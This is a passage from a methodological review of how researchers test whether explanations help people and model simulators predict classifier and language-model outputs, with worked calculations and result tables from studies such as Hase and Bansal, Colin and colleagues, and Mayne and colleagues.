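### Balancing right and wrong outputs

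Suppose that the loan classifier is right about 90% of applications and that a participant can tell perfectly who will repay. By ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer, this participant matches the classifier 90% of the time. More generally, if the classifier is right on a share m of the items, the participant judges a share h of them correctly, and their mistakes are independent, then

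match rate = m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)

The second term covers items that the participant and the classifier both get wrong, since with only two possible answers they must then agree. A participant who judges 80% of applicants correctly matches this classifier 74% of the time without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier is right on only half of the test items, the match rate is 50%, no matter how well the participant judges applicants.

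Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of four kinds of item. In a test of 100 loan applications, these would be 25 that the classifier rightly approves, 25 that it wrongly approves, 25 that it rightly refuses and 25 that it wrongly refuses. Always giving the true answer scores 50%, and so does always answering "refuse". In the counterfactual test, the output changed on about half of the altered copies, so always predicting "no change" also scores about 50%.

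The first round is necessary even with balancing. In the forward test, students matched about 70% of the classifiers' outputs before seeing any explanations. They had already studied 16 examples, and they may have shared some of the classifiers' mistakes, for example by misreading the same ambiguous review. Comparing later results with 50% would have wrongly attributed about 20 points to the explanations.

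Balanced tests also misrepresent how well people predict the model in everyday use. Someone who predicts 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the mistakes scores 65% on a balanced test. On ordinary applications, where only one output in ten is a mistake, the same person would score 85%. Readers can calculate both figures if a paper reports accuracy on correct outputs and on mistakes separately. For a test with bird photographs, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports separately how often people chose the model's label and how often they chose the true one.

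Another solution is to choose a task where people can't work out the true answer. In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder for participants to use what they knew about mushrooms.

Requiring participants to answer every question prevents a different distortion. An Anchors explanation gives a rule that applies to only some inputs. If a rule covers 10 of 50 applications and is always right about them, a participant who may skip questions can answer only those 10 and score 100%. A participant who has to answer everything and guesses on the other 40 would get about 30 of the 50 right, or 60%. The 100% score would hide how few applications the rule covers. Researchers can instead allow skipping and deduct points for it.

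### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal ran their tests in person with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. The other 29 gave 2,166 responses. Ten of them took part twice, with different data and a different kind of explanation the second time.

One classifier judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were LIME, Anchors, prototypes, a decision-boundary method that lists edits that would flip the output, and a composite of all four. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test:

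| | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records from 70.7% to 82.0%, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test from 63.1% to 72.7%. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain of 5 points. The composite did not clearly help with either type of data, which suggests that giving people more explanations at once does not guarantee better predictions.

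One original review complained about a film but said it had a funny moment or two, and the classifier classified it as positive. The altered copy kept the words "funny" and "moment", which LIME had marked as the main positive evidence, and the output stayed positive. With LIME or prototypes, 5 of 6 predictions of this output were right, up from 3 of 6.

The other review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchors gave that word alone as the condition for a positive output. The altered copy said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no basis for a prediction. LIME gave very small weights to all three words that changed, yet the output flipped to negative. After seeing the explanations, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right. An explanation can correctly list what supported an output without showing what would change it.

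### Few participants and a second look

Both significant gains may be due to chance. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and the two that passed the usual threshold of 0.05 had p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more of the 20 would pass by chance about 26% of the time. This figure is rough because each response is counted once by type of data and again by type of test. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025, and neither gain passes that threshold.

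The study is also smaller than its number of responses suggests. It had 39 individual tests for ten combinations of data and explanation, or about four per combination. One student who was good at reading LIME's weights could have changed the result considerably.

Some of the gains may also come from repetition, because the explanations always came with a second look at the same material. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of repetition, a study needs a control group that repeats every phase without explanations.

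Although Hase and Bansal had no such group, comparing the five kinds of explanation gives a rough idea of how much repetition helped, because everyone had the same second look. In the forward test, the average change across the five groups was only 0.2 points, so repetition probably didn't help much there. In the counterfactual test, all five groups improved, by 6.1 points on average. Every kind of explanation may help with that test, or people may do better the second time they consider an altered copy. The gain with prototypes was only 4.3 points above the average of the other four, so repetition could account for much of it. LIME's gain on the income records is harder to attribute to repetition, since it was 8.2 points above the average of the others.

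### Separate groups and image classifiers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues criticised the fixed order in Hase and Bansal's tests and assigned each participant to a single condition. They also left out the true labels during learning, because these aren't needed for predicting the classifier and could bias people.

The test had three sessions. In each, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on seven new images. Six of the groups also saw a heatmap with each of the five images they studied, but nobody saw heatmaps during the predictions. Participants could look back at the five examples so that they had less to remember.

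A baseline group saw no heatmaps. Another group saw a placebo explanation, a map of what stands out visually in the image, which researchers can compute without the classifier. If heatmaps helped only by making people look harder at the images, the placebo should have helped too.

The researchers used three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, like the classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' study. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. For the huskies and foxes, half of the outputs that people saw were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help. About 240 people in each experiment passed the researchers' checks, or about 30 per group. These are the average accuracies over the three sessions:

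| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

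Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies and wolves. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better for the leaves. Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on the huskies is much larger than any gain in Hase and Bansal's study. It can't come from repetition, because the baseline group had the same number of sessions. Greater engagement doesn't seem to explain it either, since the placebo group did slightly worse than the baseline.

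Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo group's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their averages don't consistently support this. The placebo group scored lower than the baseline for the huskies and foxes but slightly higher for the leaves.

Without any explanations, the baseline group's accuracy rose between the first session and the last, from 55.7% to 62.9% for the huskies and from 70.1% to 78.6% for the leaves. These people studied new examples rather than the same ones again, so the figures can't be applied directly to Hase and Bansal's students. But gains this large show why a test that gives everyone the explanations last needs a control arm.

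No heatmap helped people predict the classifier's outputs on the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If it marks a fox's ears, people still have to work out whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. That is easy when the marked region is snow in one picture and grass in another, but hard when both show very similar ears. They also found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but with only three tasks, it's hard to rule out some other difference between the fox task and the others.

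Faithfulness didn't explain the failure. The fox heatmaps scored about as well on a common faithfulness measure as those for the other tasks. On the tasks where heatmaps did help people, some of the most faithful ones were among the least useful.

### Changing the output instead of predicting it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use what they had learned about a classifier to change its output. They used two classifiers that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with reviews from the same collection as Lai and Tan's study. One classifier added up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural language model.

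For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident in that output or switched to the other one. They couldn't change what the review said about the guest's stay, but they could, for example, replace "my husband and I" with "we". The screen showed the new output and confidence after each edit.

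The 173 online participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Highlighted words appeared only during training, after the participant had guessed. Each test review came immediately after a pair of training reviews, to make it easier for participants to remember what they had learned.

Some of the explanations for BERT came from a simple "student" model, which Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's outputs on 13,700 other reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to the student's weights. Another also saw lists of the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each label. The results for BERT were:

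| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted | Outputs switched in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. Participants seem to have mostly just judged the reviews for themselves. BERT is right about 90% of the time on this task and people about 60%, so by the match-rate formula, someone who ignored BERT would match it on about 58% of reviews. The group without explanations matched it on 57.1%.

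In the editing task, by contrast, people who had seen the word lists switched 31.6% of the outputs, compared with 12.4% for those who had seen no explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The student's weights alone also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker. Integrated Gradients helped people switch outputs during training (23.6% against 15.0%), but the advantage largely disappeared once the highlights were removed.

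The results probably differ because editing requires less knowledge than predicting. A loan applicant who learns that a higher income makes approval more likely knows which way to change the form, but predicting the decision also requires knowing how income weighs against debts, missed payments and every other factor. Someone can therefore learn something true and useful about a classifier without getting better at predicting it, and a study that measured only predictions would have missed the benefit of the word lists.

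Editing is also an imperfect measure of what people know about a classifier. In Arora and colleagues' test, people could find a successful edit by trial and error, so some switched outputs reflect persistence more than knowledge. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, because every group had the same live feedback.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their edits. Participants could change only one property of a wine, and they switched the output 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with decision trees. Those figures are well below the accuracies for predicting outputs, and the researchers conclude that editing is harder. They may be right, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing between two outputs is right half the time, while a random change to a wine might seldom switch the output. In their preliminary study, some participants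 repeated an earlier change whether or not it suited the new case.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

Arora and colleagues found that some people could influence a classifier without being able to predict its outputs. In a study by Baer and colleagues, some people gave the wrong account of how a simulated AI worked even though they could predict what it would do.

In their experiment with artificial curves, the researchers set the AI's labels themselves instead of using a real classifier. They gave one label to curves with a peak and another to curves with a valley, so they knew exactly which stretch of each curve a correct explanation should highlight. To make explanations less correct, they shifted the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch, without changing its general appearance. The highlights remained visible during the test but didn't reveal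 the answer, because peaks and valleys received the same kind of highlight and could occur anywhere on the curve.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two people independently compared each description with the real rule and then settled their disagreements.

| Correctness of the highlights | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
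| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Participants predicted the classifier's outputs clearly less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made little difference, probably because most people were already close to guessing at 70%. Nobody in those two groups scored above 75%. Less correct highlights seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

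Among the people who saw fully correct highlights, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test labels correctly, but only 12 of them described the right rule. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people are unlikely to have just been lucky, since guessing produces 16 or more correct answers only about 0.6% of the time.

They must have learned something, but it isn't clear what. Some may have recognised the relevant shapes without being able to describe the difference. Others may have used a different pattern that usually led to the same answer. A single written question can't distinguish these possibilities, and Baer and colleagues suggest interviewing people or asking them to think aloud.

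People who described the right rule didn't always predict well either. Of the 17 who did so after seeing highlights that were 85% correct, 9 scored below 80%. They may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place when the highlight was slightly off. A few may have written the word "peaks" without fully understanding the rule.

A participant who relies on a pattern that only usually holds could score well on an imitation test and still give loan applicants bad advice. Suppose the classifier refuses everyone in the marked-down district and approves everyone else, and a test contains 50 applications of each kind. In the district, 45 of the 50 applicants rent their homes, while 5 of the other 50 do. A participant who wrongly believes that the classifier refuses tenants will predict 90 of the 100 outputs correctly. That participant might advise a neighbour in the district to buy a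 house on the same street before applying again, and the classifier would still refuse the neighbour.

Researchers can expose the mistake by choosing cases on which the two rules disagree. If the test has 25 tenants and 25 homeowners from the district, and the same numbers from elsewhere, someone who believes in the tenant rule will score only 50%. Counterfactual simulation can also expose the mistake, because that person will predict the same decision when only the postcode on a form changes. A high score on ordinary cases is evidence that people can predict decisions on similar cases, which may be all an applicant wants. Showing that they know why the classifier decides as it does requires cases that separate the real rule from the plausible wrong ones.

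## Imitation tests for language models

A language model can explain its answers in words rather than a heatmap, so readers can try to apply the stated reason to new cases. Suppose the bank's model rejects an application and its explanation is that the applicant's debts are high relative to income. A reader would expect the model to approve the same applicant with much smaller debts, and would have no reason to expect a different decision if only the postcode changed. Counterfactual simulation can test such expectations. People see a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question. They predict the model's answer to the altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

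### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use counterfactual simulation for free-form written explanations. In one of its examples, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly isn't hard to find. The explanation was factually correct but gave a false idea of how the model would behave.

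For each explanation of a yes/no answer, the researchers had language models write ten altered questions. Online annotators, who had passed a qualifying exam, then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so a question about pigs and chopsticks would drop out of the score. Two measures use the questions that remain:

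precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer ÷ questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words that two questions share by the number of different words in the pair. If the refusal above implies a decision on 6 of 10 altered applications and the model's decisions match on 5 of those 6, the precision is 5/6, or 83%. If pairs of those 6 applications have an average similarity of 0.4, the generality is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. Generality matters because an explanation that implies very little can easily be precise.

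Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions. Reasoning written before the answer did not do substantially better than a justification written afterwards. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, which is how factually correct and coherent people find an explanation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

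To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations.

Precision doesn't measure how much an explanation helps, because nobody made predictions without one. Someone who knew only the model's first answer might also have been right 80% of the time. Precision also leaves out many questions, since only 53% to 59% of the altered yes/no questions written by GPT models had an implied answer. If 57% have one and a reader guesses on the rest, 80% precision gives an overall accuracy of about 67%.

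### People and simulators on the same questions

Hong and Roth (January 2026) tested 28 student volunteers and two simulators, which are models that take the participant's place. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without explanations and then with them.

The researchers altered the questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set of follow-up questions, and four kinds of edit produced the other sets:

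| Edit | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin? |
| Swap the key term | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Change the quantifier | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add context | Is this animal a good pet? | Is this animal, a large wild tiger, a good pet? |

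People's accuracy depended much more on the kind of question than on the explanation:

| Altered questions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Swapped term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
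| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, people made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 with explanations than without, a gain that could easily be chance. They always predicted without explanations first, so practice could also account for some of it. Yet their average confidence in their predictions rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply directly to the new question. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

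The simulators seemed to benefit far more. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1 about 15. But much of that gain came from declining to guess less often. Simulators could decline, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. The table shows the simulators' results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the questions GPT-4 wrote. The last column is calculated by assuming a coin toss wherever the simulator declined.

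| Simulator | Questions attempted | Accuracy, declining counted as wrong | Accuracy with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, without explanations | 56.6% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with explanations | 91.4% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1, without explanations | 76.8% | 66.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1, with explanations | 91.9% | 80.9% | 85.0% |

Coin tosses cut both gains roughly in half, to about 16 and 7 points. Both are still well above the 1-point gain for people on questions written by GPT-4.

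The simulators were also poor at reproducing people's predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same yes/no prediction as people about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match 50% of the time. With explanations, agreement ranged from 82% on questions with added context to 30% on those with reversed assumptions. GPT-4.1 was the better predictor, but it agreed with people slightly less often, about 57% of the time on average.

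### Normalized simulatability gain

A gain of 5 points is a larger share of what remains to be gained at 90% accuracy than at 60%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this with a measure called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative NSG would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

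The altered questions came from real data. The researchers took records about, for example, heart patients or employees, and paired each with another real record that differed in at most two features. This avoids the nonsensical cases that random edits can produce. Five language models made the predictions, and no people took part. Results for 6 of the 18 models that explained themselves were:

| Model explaining itself | Without explanations | With explanations | NSG |
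|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG overall. It rose with size among the Qwen models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on those dilemmas.

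No explanation could bring the NSG to 100% for these models, because they sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 77.8%. The NSG with its explanations was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The result also depends on which model makes the predictions. The published accuracies, averaged over the predicted models, imply an NSG of about 34% with Qwen 3 32B as the predictor and 23% with Gemini 3 Flash. So dividing by the room for improvement doesn't make results from different predictors comparable.

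The explanations helped partly by correcting a bias in the predictor models, which too often predicted that a small change in the record would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. A general warning against predicting too many changes might have had some of the same effect. People may not have this bias, in which case the explanations would help them less.

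The researchers tested whether a model's own explanation has special value by replacing it with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had a higher NSG in all five families, with the largest difference for GPT-5 models (35.9% against 31.7%) and the smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%). The replacement explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model they were explaining.

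Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as privileged self-knowledge, but a simpler account also fits. A model that associates heart disease mainly with age may use age both when it judges a patient and when it writes a justification. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than another model's would, even if the model had not observed how it reached the answer.

Explanations can also mislead in individual cases even when they help on average. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Some predictors may have been wrong without it too, so these figures don't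 measure how often explanations caused the mistakes.

### No gain on unexpected behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a much less favourable result. They had an AI agent search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the same error in 1 of 30.

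Simulators had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers left out edits with effects in between. All the simulators saw the original conversation, and the test measured whether they did better when they also saw the model's explanation of its behaviour.

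Explanations from Qwen3-8B and from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers then trained both Qwen models to explain themselves, using tens of thousands of the agent's findings as examples. The new explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently claimed that specific edits would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so wrong claims could reduce their accuracy more.

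The choice of model doesn't explain why this result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues, because both studies tested Qwen 3 8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29.2% on structured records but gave no gain on unexpected behaviour. Simulator strength doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since both studies used weak and strong simulators.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task explains this. A patient's record contains a short list of features, and an explanation can name the ones that mattered, but in a long conversation almost any detail might matter, including the name of a parameter.

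How the researchers chose cases may also matter. Mayne and colleagues sampled records without looking for odd answers, and a model that behaves sensibly can often predict its own behaviour by giving the sensible reason. The August study kept only behaviour that the agent found surprising, where the sensible reason is more likely to be wrong.

The simulators in the August study also started with more information. They saw the model's whole response, which might already reveal some of its reasons, while the predictors of structured records saw only a short answer. An explanation therefore had less to add in the August study.

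The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. A single study could separate the differences by including ordinary and surprising behaviour from the same conversations, and by showing some simulators the full response and others only a summary of what the model did.

The bank's results would depend heavily on the choice of cases. If its model refuses most people because of debts and missed payments, explanations that mention these will predict most of its decisions. They could get a high NSG on a random sample of applications and still mislead everyone in the marked-down district.

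Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged self-knowledge and found none. They trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. With the same training data, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This makes the simpler account of the advantage of self-explanations on structured records more plausible. It doesn't directly contradict that advantage, because the trained models made yes/no predictions instead of writing explanations.

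### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

Researchers can test feature attributions the same way by putting them into words. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared verbalized attributions with models' own explanations. Three small language models answered questions about passages. GPT-5-mini then simulated them by predicting their answers to 1,204 other questions about the same passages.

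The attributions came from a method that, like LIME, runs altered copies of the input through the model. A fixed template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence", followed by a quotation from the passage. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that the simulator predicted exactly, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
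|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Written reasoning helped most, followed by whole sentences, and single words did not help. Rewriting the attributions to be more fluent removed most of their benefit. For Llama, the sentence the method picked added 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5.

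However, the instructions printed in the paper have a serious flaw, because they gave the simulator both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the simulator facts it needs to answer the second question, even if the explanation reveals nothing about the model. In one example, the reasoning about the first question included the fact that the passage contained nothing about an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The second question asked when that office was founded, so the simulator could correctly predict that the model would decline to answer.

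When the simulator saw reasoning from one of the other two models, it still got, on average, 87% to 94% of the gain it got from the reasoning of the model it was predicting. This also indicates that most of the benefit came from information about the passage. Showing the passage in every condition would separate this benefit from what the simulator learns about the model.

The benefit of highlighted sentences also depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the most important sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while written reasoning still added 17.9. GPT-5-mini did worse when given both the most important sentence and the most important word than when given the sentence alone, which is hard to explain except as sensitivity to wording.

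### Student models

A student model is another substitute for a person. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues train student models to imitate the model under study. Some students get explanations during training and others don't. None get them in the final test, so an explanation can't raise a student's score by giving away the answer. SimEvals also train an algorithm, but give it the explanations when it makes its predictions.

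Hong and Roth ran a version of this test with a small language model as the student. They trained one student only on the teacher's answers and another to reproduce the teacher's explanations as well. Both students then answered new questions about passages without seeing any explanations from the teacher.

Highlighted sentences had helped a simulator that could read them during the test, but the students learned nothing lasting about the teacher from them. The highlights' effect on exact matches was −1.0 points for Llama, zero for Mistral and +0.2 for Qwen. Training on written reasoning, by contrast, added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

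The gain from reasoning has two possible causes. The student may have learned how the teacher behaves, or it may have become better at reading passages, which would also make it match a fairly accurate teacher more often. Separately scoring the questions that the teacher got wrong would help distinguish the two.

### Leakage-adjusted scores

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* also uses a simulator, a language model called T5, to predict outputs from explanations that may leak them. Each item i gets a score:

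gᵢ = (1 if T5 is right with the input and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if T5 is right with the input alone, otherwise 0)

An explanation counts as leaking if T5 can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. The adjusted score is:

LAS = ½ × (average gᵢ where the explanation leaks + average gᵢ where it doesn't)

One item asked when people buy more products, and the model chose "economic boom". The human-written explanation was just "being able to use", one of the other options. T5 predicted the model's answer correctly without this explanation and incorrectly with it, so the item scored −1.

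The equal weighting can make the result depend on very few items. One collection had an estimated leakage rate of 97%. At that rate, only 30 of 1,000 explanations wouldn't leak, and each would count about 32 times as much as a leaking one. Researchers should report both averages and the number of items behind each.

The adjustment also doesn't detect explanations that help by supplying missing facts. A quoted sentence might not reveal the answer on its own but still let the simulator work it out when it is also given the question.

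### Why a simulator's gain may not be a person's

Simulators can reproduce some human judgements well. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On yes/no questions, kappa was 0.504 between two people and 0.486 between a person and GPT-4. But the annotators followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. Simulators were far worse at matching the volunteers in Hong and Roth's January study, who could predict the model however they liked.

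A simulator may also share the model's mistakes, as those in Poché and colleagues' study apparently did, and it may be swayed by different details than people are. The trained explanations in the August study helped some simulators and harmed others, and the study gives no evidence of which simulators people would resemble.

Even a simulator that usually agrees with people could misestimate how much explanations help them. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy on yes/no questions from 60% to 62% and the simulator's from 60% to 75%. With explanations, the two could still give the same answer to as many as 87% of the questions, although the simulator's gain is more than seven times as large.

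Researchers who want to use a simulator should compare how much explanations help the simulator with how much they help people, as well as comparing individual predictions. They could give both several kinds of explanation, with the same questions and background information, and require both to guess when unsure. If the explanations that help the simulator most also help people most, researchers can use the simulator to narrow down which new explanations to test on people.

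## Participants, sample size and analysis

To establish how much explanations help people, a study needs enough suitable human participants; a simulator can't replace them. For all three tests, researchers must decide whom to recruit, how to check that participants understood what they saw, and how to analyse answers that are not independent of each other.

### Whom to recruit

| Participants | What they can show | Main limitation |
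|---|---|---|
| Online workers | How people without special knowledge use an explanation on a simplified task | They may know little about the subject, and some let AI answer for them |
| Students with technical training | Whether an explanation helps people who are able to read it | They may know more about models than the eventual users, and less about lending |
| Practitioners who build models | Whether an explanation helps people find and repair faults | Few are available, and they may already have views about the method |
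| Domain experts, such as loan officers | Whether an explanation improves decisions in real work | They are expensive, so studies are often too small to detect modest effects |

The choice of participants should depend on who will use the explanations. In a study of a loan classifier, for example, online workers are reasonable substitutes for applicants, who also have no training, but poor substitutes for loan officers, who know enough about lending to question an explanation.

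Entry requirements also narrow the population. Baer and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree. Hase and Bansal chose students with some technical training because the explanations they tested involved conditional probabilities, so their results provide little evidence about applicants unfamiliar with them.

Researchers who don't know whether expertise matters can recruit more than one group, as *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) did with lay people, law students and lawyers. A lending study could give the same files to 200 online workers and 30 loan officers. If the explanations helped the workers but clearly harmed the officers' performance, the bank would know not to rely on the workers' results. Similar averages would be less conclusive, because 30 officers are too few to rule out a sizeable difference between the groups.

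### Whether people read the explanation as intended

Many studies check that participants understand the task, but participants who do can still misread the explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each of the 316 online participants saw either SHAP feature attributions or curves showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

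Each participant answered ten questions, all with the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six. For example, an attribution can't show whether a better record of on-time payments would raise the applicant's score.

Some participants had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. With attributions, they got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With curves, they recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones. All nine people interviewed earlier had treated the slope or shape of a curve as a sign of how much that feature counted towards the score, which the curve doesn't show.

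Other participants could first question a chatbot about the explanation. When the chatbot pointed out what an attribution couldn't show, people recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions. When it also offered an explanation that answered their question, they recognised 65.7%. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they weren't just more willing to choose "cannot tell". But they spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

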